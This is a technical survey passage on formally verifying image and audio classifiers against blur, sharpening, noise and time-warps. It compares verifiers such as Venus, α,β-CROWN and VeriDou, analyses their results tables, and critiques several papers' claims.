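Brückner and Lomuscio used the same four sets of networks for which the neighbourhood box had produced no proofs. They also used the same verifier, Venus, but now with input splitting. They tested box blur, sharpening and motion blur at four angles, with kernel sizes 3, 5, 7 and 9 and strength limits of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They label vertical motion blur 0° and horizontal motion blur 90°. Each query had a time limit of 1,800 seconds.

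Venus timed out on none of the roughly 23,600 queries in the experiment. The table shows how many it verified with the strength ranging up to 1. In each remaining case, it found a strength at which the network gives the wrong label.

| Networks (queries per cell) | Size | Box blur | Sharpen | Motion 0° | Motion 45° | Motion 90° | Motion 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist_fc (45) | 3 | 44 | 45 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 42 |
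| | 9 | 9 | 43 | 26 | 16 | 36 | 13 |
| oval21 (30) | 3 | 22 | 29 | 25 | 23 | 27 | 22 |
| | 9 | 10 | 26 | 13 | 11 | 18 | 14 |
| sri_resnet_a (72) | 3 | 54 | 66 | 63 | 60 | 59 | 52 |
| | 9 | 18 | 58 | 34 | 21 | 37 | 21 |
| resnet18 (50) | 3 | 32 | 46 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 35 |
| | 9 | 10 | 40 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 21 |

Proofs took about two seconds each on the small MNIST networks and between 75 and 300 seconds, on average, on ResNet18. The larger network slowed Venus down without defeating it, and Brückner and Lomuscio found that the size and strength of the filter affected the results much more than the size of the network did. The next table shows this for box blur on ResNet18, again as the number verified out of 50:

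| Size | Strength up to 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 | 45 | 43 | 37 | 32 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 | 35 | 24 | 22 |
| 7 | 46 | 42 | 38 | 22 | 14 |
| 9 | 46 | 43 | 37 | 22 | 10 |

Four of the 50 images fail even under the mildest blur, although ResNet18 classifies all 50 correctly when they are sharp. Failures under the strongest blur in the table, a 9×9 box blur, are less concerning because it averages over more than a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, and a person might not recognise the result either.

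Each counterexample is a named filter at a known strength, so it is easier to act on than one from the neighbourhood box. But a proof adds less to ordinary testing here than it does for a norm ball, because strength is the only variable and a tester who tried several hundred values would probably find most of the failures. The proof rules out failures between the tested strengths.

Sharpening was much easier to certify than blur. At size 9 and full strength on mnist_fc, Venus verified 43 of 45 queries for sharpening and 9 for box blur. Brückner and Lomuscio suggest that this is because blur destroys information, whereas sharpening emphasises texture and can strengthen edges. The size of the pixel changes hardly accounts for the difference. Box blur moves each pixel towards an average of its surroundings, and sharpening moves it away from a similar average. On the edge image, 9×9 box blur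 changes the pixels next to the edge by 4/9, and 9×9 sharpening changes them by 2/5.

The sharpening certificates have a small gap, however, because the perturbation layer does not clip pixel values to between 0 and 1 as camera software would. On the edge image, sharpening pushes pixels below 0 and above 1, and the proofs cover the image with those out-of-range values, not the clipped image that a phone would save. In this case, clipping restores the original image. A verifier could handle clipping, since clipping a value x is the same as computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), but this would add two ReLUs per pixel and the path would no longer be straight.

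The direction of motion blur mattered most on MNIST. At size 9 and full strength, Venus verified 36 of 45 queries for horizontal blur, 26 for vertical blur, and 16 and 13 for the two diagonals. The diagonals may have had fewer proofs partly because nine pixels along a diagonal cover about 1.4 times the distance of nine pixels in a row. But distance can't fully explain the effect of direction, because on ResNet18 the 135° diagonal had the most proofs of any angle at this size. A certificate for one direction therefore doesn't reliably predict the results for others.

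Duong and colleagues later ran one-filter sets at seven angles, 15° apart, as a comparison for their own method. They used kernel sizes 5, 7 and 9 on five sets of networks, with 300 queries per angle. All three of their verifiers produced the fewest proofs at 45°. For example, α,β-CROWN verified 138 queries at 45°, compared with 169 at both 0° and 90°. Duong and colleagues conclude from the overall stability of the results that robustness is not tied to specific geometric properties, but this seems too strong given the drop at 45°.

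Unlike the 2025 experiment, their runs had timeouts. With a limit of 30 seconds and some networks for harder datasets, Venus timed out on 124 of the 300 queries at 0°, and NeuralSAT on 48. One-variable problems are easy by the standards of the field, but a large network can still make them slow to solve.

### Sound, heart recordings and time-warps

The same construction works for any signal that can be filtered. For example, a sound recording is a list of numbers, and its kernel is a short list of weights. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* introduces VeriS, a tool that places a layer computing z(P ∗ x − x) + x before the network, where P is the target kernel. This is Brückner and Lomuscio's layer in different notation. The paper does not cite them, and its statement that such verification was impossible before VeriS is wrong for image filters.

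The experiments covered networks that recognise spoken commands or classify heart rhythms, and three image classifiers. The filters for sound and heart recordings were low-pass (which smooths a signal), high-pass (which keeps its rapid changes) and echo. The filter for images was motion blur at 0°, 45° and 90°. VeriS also handles time-warps, which stretch some parts of a recording and compress others.

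The headline result is that VeriS, with NeuralSAT as its verifier, solved 4,289 of 5,508 problems, or 78%, within 60 seconds. The limit for filters was in fact only 30 seconds, and 60 applied to time-warps. The paper's abstract describes the 78% as verified, but "solved" includes counterexamples. The number of proofs was 3,529, or 64%, and it varied a lot between the types of problem:

| Type of problem | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
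|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur, images | 1,620 | 1,099 | 456 | 65 |
| Filters, spoken commands | 1,080 | 1,005 | 46 | 29 |
| Filters, heart recordings | 864 | 478 | 258 | 128 |
| Time-warps, both kinds of recording | 1,944 | 947 | 0 | 997 |

For images alone, VeriS proved 68% of the problems and found counterexamples for 28%. It proved fewer problems as the maximum strength z increased, from 523 of 540 with z up to 0.1 to 374 with z up to 0.5 and 202 with z up to 1. With z up to 1, it found more counterexamples (294) than proofs. The diagonal was again the hardest direction, with 330 proofs compared with 386 at 0° and 383 at 90°.

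Time-warps also depend on a single variable, but VeriS left about half of them unsolved. A time-warp moves each sample by an amount proportional to z and then interpolates between neighbouring samples. The result is not linear in z, so the perturbation layer becomes a small network with its own ReLUs, and the combined network can have 48 million units. The first version of this small network contained absolute values, and no time-warp problem was solvable until the paper's optimisations merged some layers and rewrote |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Blur is easier because the image changes linearly with the blur's strength, so its layer adds no ReLUs.

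### What strength means

The straight path has a drawback, which is that strength is not the length of the blur. The formula for x(z) can also be written as (1 − z)x̄ + zy, a mixture of the sharp image and the fully filtered one. The result is like a double exposure. For a nine-pixel motion blur, z = 1/2 describes a camera that stays still for half of the exposure and sweeps across nine pixels during the other half. A camera that moves steadily across five pixels produces a different picture, as a horizontal blur of the edge image shows:

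| Filter | Pixel values across the edge |
|---|---|
| Nine-pixel blur, z = 1/2 | 0.06, 0.11, 0.17, 0.22, 0.78, 0.83, 0.89, 0.94 |
| Five-pixel blur, z = 1 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 |

The half-strength blur keeps a sharp jump of 0.56 in the middle and adds a faint haze on both sides. The five-pixel blur turns the edge into an even ramp. No other strength of the nine-pixel kernel matches the ramp, because its outermost weights are z/9, which are zero only when z = 0.

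A certificate for a nine-pixel blur up to full strength therefore does not cover the three-, five- and seven-pixel blurs. On ResNet18, for example, Venus verified 19 of the 50 images for motion blur at 135° and strengths up to 1 at size 7, and 21 at size 9. There were no timeouts, so at least two images passed with the longer blur and failed with the shorter one. The same happened with box blur at strengths up to 0.6, where Venus verified 35 images at size 5 and 38 at size 7.

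### Covering every length up to a limit

More variables can close this gap. Duong and colleagues give a general formula for mixing n target kernels K₁, …, Kₙ with the identity kernel Id:

K = Σ zᵢKᵢ + (1 − Σ zᵢ) · Id, with every zᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ zᵢ ≤ 1

If the four targets are horizontal blurs of three, five, seven and nine pixels, setting z₂ = 1 and the other variables to 0 gives exactly the five-pixel blur. The full set contains every weighted average of the sharp image and the four blurred ones. The formula is linear in the variables, with Aᵢ = Kᵢ − Id and B = Id, so the perturbation layer works as before but has four inputs.

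The set also contains the kernels for the lengths in between. A steady movement across six pixels, centred on the middle of a pixel, covers five pixels completely and half of the next one at each end, so the five inner weights are 1/6 and the two outer ones 1/12. Mixing 5/12 of the five-pixel kernel with 7/12 of the seven-pixel kernel gives the same weights. A similar mixture exists for every other length in between, including fractions of a pixel. One proof over the four variables would therefore cover every steady, centred, horizontal blur up to nine pixels long.

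The variables must sum to at most 1, which is difficult to enforce because verifiers usually accept a separate range for each input. If each zᵢ can range from 0 to 1 independently, they can all be 1 at once. The centre weight is then 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + 1/9 − 3, about −2.2, and the kernel is nothing like a blur. A proof over this larger set would still be valid, but a counterexample might rely on a kernel that violates the sum condition. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* raises this objection to using several variables.

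Part of the obstacle was VNN-LIB, the file format that verifiers share. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 1.0 could not express linear constraints such as this one. They report that version 2.0, released in 2026, was developed to remove such limits, although tools in that year's contest went back to the older version when they met something they did not support. A verifier that splits the input ranges into pieces can also get around the problem by discarding every piece in which the smallest values of the variables already add up to more than 1.

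Blur length has an even simpler solution, which needs no sum constraint. Each intermediate length is a mixture of just two neighbouring kernels, so the steady blurs form a path with four straight sections, from the sharp image to the three-pixel blur and on to five, seven and nine pixels. A verifier can check each section with one variable. For lengths between five and seven pixels, for example, B is the five-pixel kernel and A is the seven-pixel kernel minus the five-pixel one. The theorem of Brückner and Lomuscio allows this choice, although B is always the identity in their experiments. Four one-variable queries would cover every length up to nine pixels without including the unrealistic mixtures.

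The same shortcut does not work for the direction of the blur. Mixing a horizontal blur kernel with a diagonal one produces a lopsided cross, and no mixture of the two is a blur at 30°. Duong and colleagues object to all sets built from a few target kernels for this reason, and instead let the kernel's entries vary separately.

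## Varying every kernel entry and adding pixel noise

A shaking hand may move at an angle between the target kernels, and it may also slow down during the exposure, which leaves more weight at one end of the smear. Duong and colleagues point out that sets built from target kernels miss these lopsided smears too, because the kernel's entries must all change together in fixed proportions. Their tool, VeriDou, gives each entry its own variable. It also lets every pixel of the filtered image vary slightly and independently, because a camera on a moving car is subject to vibration and sensor noise at the same time.

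### One variable per kernel entry

In VeriDou, a k×k kernel has the form

K = Id + Σ zᵢⱼUᵢⱼ, with lᵢⱼ ≤ zᵢⱼ ≤ uᵢⱼ

where Id is the identity kernel, Uᵢⱼ has a 1 at position (i, j) and zeros elsewhere, and the user chooses the limits lᵢⱼ and uᵢⱼ. The paper calls these kernels universal, though "free-entry" describes them better. Convolution with Uᵢⱼ only shifts the image, so the filtered image is the original plus a weighted sum of k² shifted copies. This is linear in the variables, so the perturbation layer works as it did for a single filter, with more inputs.

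To cover every direction from 0° to 45°, the user marks each position that a blur line crosses as it rotates and fixes all other entries at zero. Duong and colleagues give this 5×5 example, in which 0° means horizontal:

```
z₁₁   0    0    0    0
z₂₁  z₂₂   0    0    0
z₃₁  z₃₂  z₃₃  z₃₄  z₃₅
 0    0    0   z₄₄  z₄₅
 0    0    0    0   z₅₅
```

Each of the eleven free entries may range from 0 to 1/5. Setting the middle row to 1/5 and the rest to 0 gives horizontal blur, and doing the same with the diagonal gives blur at 45°. Setting only z₂₁, z₂₂, z₃₃, z₄₄ and z₄₅ to 1/5 gives blur at about 30°. The set also contains uneven blurs, such as a middle row of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

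The weights in that last kernel sum to 0.85, so it darkens the image by 15%. The method doesn't require the weights to sum to 1. In the example, the sum can be anything from 0 to 2.2, so a flat grey patch of value 0.4 can become anything from 0 to 0.88.

When every entry is at its lower limit of 0, the filtered image is black, so a verifier could certify images of at most one class, as with the blank image in the neighbourhood box. The experiments must have used different limits, because α,β-CROWN verified 135 of 300 free-entry problems at 0°, on networks with 10 to 200 classes. The paper does not state these limits where it describes the experiments, although they largely determine how many counterexamples exist.

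The example also omits the identity term that the definition adds. Restoring the term while keeping the limits at 0 and 1/5 makes the centre weight at least 1 and the sum between 1 and 3.2. The set then contains no five-pixel blur, because such a blur needs a centre weight of 1/5. The centre variable would have to go down to −4/5 to include one.

This matters for the paper's main theorem, which states that free-entry sets contain every set built from target kernels. The proof takes a mixture of target kernels, subtracts the identity kernel, and uses each entry of the difference as the value of the corresponding variable. This reproduces the mixture exactly, but the proof doesn't show that the values lie within the limits. Suppose each variable can range from −0.1 to 0.1. A five-pixel motion blur of strength z lowers the centre weight by 0.8z, so the set contains this blur only up to strength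 1/8. A certificate for the free-entry set would then leave out most of what a one-filter certificate covers.

### Adding noise to the filtered image

The noise term adds a number rₚ between −ε and ε to each pixel p. A mask C, made of ones and zeros, switches the noise on or off at each pixel. The full formula is

x = x̄ + Σ zᵢⱼ(x̄ ∗ Uᵢⱼ) + C · r

A single linear layer computes the perturbed image from all the kernel variables followed by all the noise variables. Its weight matrix has two blocks. One holds the shifted copies of the image, and the other is an identity matrix that passes each noise value to its own pixel. The layer's constant term is the original image. Like the one-filter layer, it adds no ReLUs and does not clip pixel values, so a black pixel can become negative.

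The edge image shows how the two kinds of variable combine. With a 3×3 free-entry kernel, let m be the sum of the three variables in the kernel's middle column, and let a and c be the sums for the right-hand and left-hand columns. Three of the pixels in a row then become

- last dark column: a + r₁
- first bright column: 1 + m + a + r₂
- further into the bright side: 1 + m + a + c + r₃

An averaging filter has m + a + c = 0 in this notation and leaves the third pixel at 1. When the kernel entries vary freely, the pixel values on the bright side can all rise or fall together, and the noise then changes each pixel separately.

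The input now has k² dimensions for the kernel and one for every pixel value. With a 9×9 kernel, that is 81 + 784 = 865 dimensions on MNIST. The largest images in the experiments come from TinyImageNet, a dataset of colour photographs, and have 9,408 pixel values, which brings the total to 9,489 dimensions.

One-filter problems were easy mainly because a verifier could split the input, which is no longer practical when every kernel entry varies and pixel noise is added. Halving the range of every variable once gives two pieces for a single filter, 2,048 for the eleven-entry example, and about 34 million for a full 5×5 kernel. With noise, there are far too many pieces to check, so a verifier has to split neurons instead, as it does for norm balls. Some problems fall in between, such as a benchmark on uneven brightness whose extra layer has 16 inputs, described by Müller, Brix and colleagues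 (2022) in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*.

### Whether the noise comes before or after the blur

Duong and colleagues remark that the order of blur and noise leads to different patterns but that the final form of the network is identical. The second half of this is wrong. If the noise comes first, the filter acts on it too:

(x̄ + r) ∗ K = x̄ ∗ K + r ∗ K = x̄ ∗ K + r + Σ zᵢⱼ(r ∗ Uᵢⱼ)

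The last sum multiplies kernel variables by noise variables. A linear layer cannot compute such products, and a verifier would have to approximate them. The paper's formula for this order looks the same as the formula for the other order only because its weight matrix, which is supposed to be constant, contains r.

The experiments add the noise after the blur, which is the right order for a camera. Motion and poor focus spread the light before it reaches the sensor, and the sensor's electronics then add noise.

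For averaging filters, a proof that covers noise added after the filter also covers noise added before it, provided the noise may affect every pixel. By the argument behind the neighbourhood box, the filtered noise r ∗ K stays between −ε and ε everywhere, so it is already among the noise patterns the proof allows. A proof for noise added before the filter doesn't cover noise added after it, because the filter can shrink the earlier noise. For example, 3×3 box blur reduces noise that alternates between +0.04 and −0.04 in a chequerboard pattern to about 0.004, whereas noise added afterwards keeps its full size.

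Sharpening is the practical exception. A phone sharpens a picture after the sensor has added its noise, and the absolute values of the weights in the 3×3 sharpening kernel sum to 3, so noise of ±0.04 can grow to ±0.12. The eleven-entry example can also amplify the noise, by a factor of 2.2 when every entry is 1/5, so the guarantee that one order covers the other depends on the weights summing to 1.

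### Results for single directions

Duong and colleagues tested five sets of networks, with 270,000 to 3.8 million parameters each. Three of them, mnist_fc, oval21 and sri_resnet_a, also appear in Brückner and Lomuscio's experiments. The other two sets classify images from CIFAR-100, which has small colour photographs in 100 classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Duong's team limited the noise to 0.04, about ten of the 256 brightness levels, and used the same kernel sizes, verifiers and 30-second limit as in their one-filter runs.

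Of the 14,340 problems, 8,400 were for single directions of motion blur, 3,240 for ranges of directions, and 2,700 for random kernels. The next table shows the combined results for the seven single directions, with 2,100 problems in each row.

| Set of inputs | Verified by α,β-CROWN | Unsafe, α,β-CROWN | Undecided, α,β-CROWN | Unsafe, NeuralSAT | Unsafe, Venus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed kernel | 1,113 | 598 | 389 | 578 | 253 |
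| Free entries | 912 | 865 | 323 | 865 | 850 |
| Free entries, noise on half the pixels | 534 | 1,198 | 368 | 1,190 | 1,129 |
| Free entries, noise on all pixels | 349 | 1,446 | 305 | 1,422 | 1,358 |

α,β-CROWN finds counterexamples for 28% of problems with a fixed kernel, 41% with free kernel entries, and 69% with noise on every pixel. The three verifiers agree closely on the last three rows, so a software error is an unlikely explanation.

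Adding noise enlarges the set of allowed perturbations, so the number of unsafe problems cannot fall. The same is true of letting the kernel entries vary, if the limits are wide enough to include the fixed kernel. The size of the increase depends on how wide the user sets the limits, and wide enough limits would make almost any network fail. Duong and colleagues conclude that networks robust to specific perturbations become much more vulnerable under the combined set, which they call a critical finding. The table supports this only for the limits used in the experiments, which the paper does not state.

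They also report that the combined set yields about three times as many counterexamples as the fixed kernels, and up to eight times as many with Venus. Much of the factor of eight comes from Venus missing counterexamples on the fixed-kernel problems. At 75°, for instance, Venus found 23, while α,β-CROWN found 73. Venus timed out on 888 of the 2,100 fixed-kernel problems but on 473 of the free-entry ones, probably because counterexamples are easier to find in a larger set.

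The paper says that 30 seconds is sufficient for modern verifiers and is a common limit in the annual contest. But Müller and colleagues report that the 2022 contest allowed 720 seconds per problem on oval21, which includes some of these networks. More time might therefore have settled some of the undecided problems.

The proofs in the last row deserve more attention than the paper gives them, because each covers far more perturbations than a proof for one fixed kernel. For 349 problems, α,β-CROWN showed that no kernel in the set, combined with noise of up to ±0.04 on each pixel, changes the label.

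### Results for ranges of directions and random kernels

For ranges of directions, the fixed-kernel method mixed kernels at, say, 0°, 15° and 30°, while the free-entry kernel covered every position that the rotating line crosses. On the range from 0° to 30°, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 48 of 270 problems with the mixed kernels and 136 with free entries. Duong and colleagues conclude that there are counterexamples at directions in between and in the surrounding regions. These numbers don't establish that there are any at directions in between, because a free-entry counterexample need not be a blur in any direction. It could be a lopsided smear, or one that also brightens the image. Running the one-filter method at 7° or 22° would test for those directly.

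These numbers are also hard to compare with those for single directions. α,β-CROWN verified 148 of 300 problems (49%) for the fixed kernel at 30°, and 189 of 270 (70%) for the mixture that includes this kernel. Adding kernels cannot make a network more robust, so the two experiments probably differed in their images, networks or limits. The supplement by Duong and colleagues also contains an error. It reports that NeuralSAT verified between 45.0% and 63.7% of the mixed-kernel problems, but its table gives 186 to 191 out of 270 (69% to 71%).

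The random kernels show what the extra dimensions cost. Here the entries came from a random distribution that programmers normally use to initialise a network's weights, and the experiment freed 20%, 50% or 100% of them. Over three groups of 300 problems, α,β-CROWN gave these answers:

| Share of entries free | Verified | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 367 | 272 | 261 |
| 50% | 289 | 213 | 398 |
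| 100% | 228 | 173 | 499 |

α,β-CROWN found fewer counterexamples when more kernel entries could vary, even though letting more entries vary should not remove any. It probably ran out of time, both to complete proofs and to search for counterexamples. When every entry could vary, it left more than half of the problems undecided.

### How close the counterexamples are to the original

When comparing networks, Duong and colleagues counted only counterexamples with an LPIPS distance of at most 0.4 from the original image, because people can learn little about a network from a counterexample that no person could recognise. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) estimates how different two images look to a person. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, describes the calculation. A program feeds both images to a trained image classifier and records the activations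 at several layers. At each layer, it scales the activations with learned weights, measures how much they differ between the two images at each position, and averages over all positions. The distance is the sum of these averages over the layers, so two identical images have a distance of 0.

The measure comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which found that it matched a large collection of human judgements much better than older formulas did. So the filter is a sensible way to remove unrecognisable images. But it does not check whether a camera could have produced an image, and a picture that is somewhat too bright can still look very much like the original.

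The 0.4 distance cutoff may also affect the comparison between fixed kernels and free entries. A verifier stops after returning one counterexample. If that is a strong blur with a distance above 0.4, the problem doesn't count, even if a milder blur would also have fooled the network. This could lower the share for fixed kernels more than for free entries, which allow many small changes.

The next table gives the share of problems with a counterexample in the paper's main comparison and in its ablation, which changes one component at a time. In the ablation, the limit on the kernel variables was either 0 or 0.1.

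| Networks | Noise 0.01 only | Kernel 0.1, noise 0.01 | Kernel 0.1, noise 0.04 | Main comparison, kernel and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval21 | 5% | 15% | 20% | 24% |
| mnist_fc | 5% | 21% | 33% | 75% |
| sri_resnet_a | 20% | 49% | 61% | 65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 85% | 88% | 99% |
| TinyImageNet | 20% | 70% | 75% | 99% |

Letting every kernel entry vary made the largest difference in the ablation, especially on CIFAR-100. On mnist_fc, the share more than doubles between the last two columns, although the main experiments also used a noise limit of 0.04. This suggests that the main comparison used kernel limits wider than 0.1.

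On TinyImageNet, the paper reports a share of 53% for fixed kernels in the main comparison and 89% for free entries without noise. Neither the 89% nor the 12% that the text gives as the starting point for mnist_fc appears on the paper's chart. The text also gives a range of 65% to 99% across the networks for kernel and noise together, but a few lines later it gives 24% for oval21.

The figures for noise alone are the most doubtful. The shares in the main comparison match those in the ablation, from 0% on CIFAR-100 to 20%, even though the main comparison's noise limit was supposedly four times as high. When the kernel could vary too, raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.04 increased the share on every set of networks. The main comparison may have reused the results for 0.01, which would make noise alone look weaker than it is.

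A result from Müller and colleagues is another reason for doubt. They describe a somewhat larger CIFAR-100 network, trained to resist noise of 1/255, whose accuracy fell from 54.57% to 40.42% under an attack of that size. It would be surprising if noise ten times as strong had no effect on similar networks, unless the experimenters had first selected images that were hard to attack.

Duong and colleagues attribute the high shares on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet to the large number of inputs and outputs. The number of inputs cannot explain the high share on CIFAR-100, because its images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10. The number of classes might explain it, since a network with 100 classes has 99 wrong labels it could predict. Training probably also contributes, at least for oval21, whose networks were trained to resist noise of 2/255.

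Their case for the wider set is strongest when each entry can vary only slightly. They suggest centring each entry on a value from a real application, such as driving, and letting it vary by a small radius. If the five entries of a horizontal blur may each change by 0.01, their sum stays between 0.95 and 1.05, and the set is a reasonable description of an imperfect smear. They also argue more broadly that people may put too much confidence in a certificate for one exact kernel when a nearly identical kernel might fool the network. This is a fair criticism of one-filter certificates, and it doesn't depend on the disputed percentages.

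### Making the weights sum to 1

The brightness problem has a simple solution. Instead of giving the centre entry its own variable, set it to 1 minus the sum of all the other entries:

K = Id + Σ zᵢⱼ(Uᵢⱼ − Id), summing over all positions except the centre

The weights now sum to 1 for any values of the variables. The kernel is still linear in the variables, so the same kind of layer works, with one fewer input. This is also the formula for mixing target kernels, with the shift kernels Uᵢⱼ as the targets. If the variables are non-negative and sum to at most 1, the formula produces all averaging filters of the given size and no others. The mixing formula therefore already allows asymmetric blurs and blurs in intermediate directions, given enough targets.

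Finally, the centre weight must not become negative. In the eleven-entry example, ten variables remain, each between 0 and 1/5. If they were all 1/5, the centre weight would be 1 − 2 = −1. The single inequality Σ zᵢⱼ ≤ 1 prevents this.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient way to bound a linear function over a box with one such inequality. Suppose the function is Σ wᵢzᵢ over the ten variables. Without the inequality, its maximum is one fifth of the sum of all positive coefficients. With it, only five variables can be at 1/5 at once, so the maximum is one fifth of the sum of the five largest coefficients, leaving out any negative ones. If all ten coefficients are 1, the bound falls from 2 to 1. Most of the computing time goes to sorting the coefficients, which takes on the order of n log n steps for n variables. For several inequalities, Zhou and colleagues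 repeat the calculation for each in turn and report 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial solver.

They also describe a faster method, which uses the inequality to shrink the box in a number of steps proportional to n. It would not help at the start here, because any single variable can reach 1/5 while the others are 0. It becomes useful after some input splitting. In a piece where six variables are at least 0.15, those six use up at least 0.9 of the total, so each of the others can be at most 0.1. Both methods are part of α,β-CROWN. On one benchmark that suits input splitting, the sorting method reduced the number of pieces from 142 million to 5.3 million, using inequalities that the verifier derived from its own bounds.

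If each variable can go up to 1, the set is a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. A simplex with 24 variables, enough for every 5×5 averaging filter, has 25 corners, whereas a box with as many variables has about 17 million. Singh, Kumar and colleagues use this in *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* to tighten the bounds on each ReLU. The ReLU curves upwards, so a flat surface through its values at the corners lies on or above it everywhere inside, and no lower flat surface does. Their method needs two backward passes through the network instead of one. In the same running time, about 0.04 seconds per image, it raised the share of verified images on one CIFAR-10 network from 33.6% to 48.0%. The tests used sets that limit the total change over all pixels, so the gain for blur could be different.

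Steady blurs in all directions from 0° to 45° need even fewer variables. Give each column of the 5×5 kernel a total weight of 1/5, and divide it between the two rows nearest to the blur line. Mixing the horizontal and diagonal kernels directly does not produce such a line, but going through an intermediate kernel does. At a slope of 1/2, or about 27°, the kernel is

```
 0    0    0    0    0
0.2  0.1   0    0    0
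 0   0.1  0.2  0.1   0
 0    0    0   0.1  0.2
 0    0    0    0    0
```

Every entry changes linearly with the slope between the horizontal kernel and this one, and again between this one and the diagonal. Two one-variable queries therefore cover every direction from 0° to 45° at full strength, with weights that always sum to 1. A 9×9 kernel needs six such queries. Covering weaker blurs adds a second variable to each query. The entries need to vary independently only for uneven or curved smears.

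## Gaussian blur of unknown width

The kernels in the last two sections depend linearly on a few variables. Gaussian blur, a common model of a lens that is slightly out of focus, does not. Its weights follow a bell curve around the centre of the kernel, and one number, the width σ in pixels, controls how far the curve spreads. The weight at position (k, l) is

K(k, l) = exp(−(k² + l²) / (2σ²)) / S(σ)

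where S(σ) is the sum of the exponentials over all kernel positions, so that the weights sum to 1. The width is rarely known in advance, so a useful certificate has to cover every σ from 0 up to a stated maximum.

### Why the width is hard to encode

The width appears inside an exponential and again in the normalising sum S(σ), so the blurred image is not a linear function of σ. Under a 3×3 Gaussian kernel, the last dark column of the edge image takes these values:

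| σ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last dark column | 0.0003 | 0.107 | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.333 |

The pixel hardly changes at first, then brightens quickly, then levels off near 1/3, its value under box blur. Replacing σ with a new variable doesn't help much. If a is the pixel value in the table, the four corner weights of the kernel are a², the four side weights are a(1 − 2a) and the centre weight is (1 − 2a)², so the kernel is still quadratic in a.

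The one-filter method could take a wide Gaussian kernel as its target and vary the strength z. The problem would stay linear but, as with motion blur, the method would cover double exposures instead of narrower blurs.

A deterministic verifier could instead replace the curved path of Gaussian kernels with short straight sections, as for motion blurs of different lengths. Here the sections differ slightly from the true kernels, and the error shrinks with the square of the section's length. If the kernel is wide enough to hold nearly the whole bell curve, a section from σ to about 1.12σ stays within roughly 1/255 of the true blur at every pixel. About a dozen sections would then cover all widths from 1 to 4 pixels. But each proof would also have to allow for noise of ±1/255 on every pixel, so splitting a single input variable would no longer be enough.

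*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied blur, haze and contrast changes on classifiers for speed-limit signs and CIFAR-10. For blur, it computed the kernel weights from the bell curve and made σ proportional to a level between 0 and 1. The abstract presents DeepCert as a method for verifying robustness to blur, but the blur experiments consist only of tests. A binary search blurs the image at one level, checks the label, and moves to a higher or lower level depending on the result, until it has narrowed the point of failure to an interval of 0.002. The formal proofs were for haze and used Marabou, a complete verifier. Haze mixes every pixel with one fixed colour, so the image changes linearly with the haze level, as it does with the strength of a single filter.

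The haze experiments show that such a search can miss failures at lower levels. For one CIFAR-10 image, the search put the network's first failure at a haze level of 0.365, but Marabou found one at 0.0723. The network was also wrong at 0.1 and 0.15 but right at 0.18 and 0.2, and a binary search that finds a correct answer at one level does not check lower ones. The two methods agreed on the 30 speed-sign images that Paterson and colleagues checked with both, so such misses may be rare. The search could also miss failures under blur, and DeepCert had no proof to rule this out.

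The blur tests are useful for choosing a network. The two convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 classified 84% and 85% of the sharp images correctly, compared with 47% to 53% for four simpler networks, but they did worse than the simpler ones above a blur level of about 0.7.

### Voting over random blurs

Randomised smoothing makes it unnecessary to encode the blur at all. It builds a new classifier around an existing network, called the base network. Given an image, the new classifier makes many randomly perturbed copies, runs the base network on each, and returns the class with the most votes. In the original version the perturbation is random noise on the pixels, which leads to certificates for ℓ2 balls. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, a framework for "transformation-specific smoothing" that they presented at a security conference in 2021, use random Gaussian blurs instead.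 (The "smoothing" in the name refers to averaging the network's answers, although here the copies happen to be blurred as well.)

The method relies on the fact that two Gaussian blurs in a row are equivalent to a single Gaussian blur whose variance, σ², is the sum of the two variances. For example, a blur with σ = 3 followed by one with σ = 4 is equivalent to a blur with σ = 5. To prove this, Li and colleagues first note that convolving an image with two kernels in turn is the same as convolving it once with the convolution of the two kernels. A Fourier transform, which describes a function as a sum of waves, turns convolution into multiplication. The transform of a Gaussian with variance α is exp(−2π²αω²) at frequency ω, so multiplying the transforms of two Gaussians adds their variances.

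Suppose a lens blurs an image with variance α before the voting classifier receives it. The classifier then adds its own blur of random variance ε, so the base network receives an image blurred with total variance α + ε. The proof therefore only has to bound how much increasing the random variance by α can change the vote.

Let ε follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. Its density at a variance t is λe^(−λt), and its mean is 1/λ. For a given sharp image, let W be the set of all variances at which the base network does not answer with the winning class. If the winning class has a share of at least p, then W has a probability of at most 1 − p:

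∫_W λe^(−λt) dt ≤ 1 − p

After the lens has added α, the total variance t has the density

λe^(−λ(t − α)) = e^(λα) · λe^(−λt) for t ≥ α, and 0 for t < α

This is the old density multiplied by the constant e^(λα), with the part below α removed. The share of votes for other classes can therefore grow by a factor of at most e^(λα), to e^(λα)(1 − p). The winning class keeps its majority as long as this is less than 1/2, which gives

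α < −ln(2(1 − p)) / λ

If the winning class has at least 90% of the votes and the mean variance 1/λ is 10, the limit on the blur's variance is −10 · ln(0.2), or about 16.1. Gaussian blurs with a width of up to about 4 pixels then cannot change the answer.

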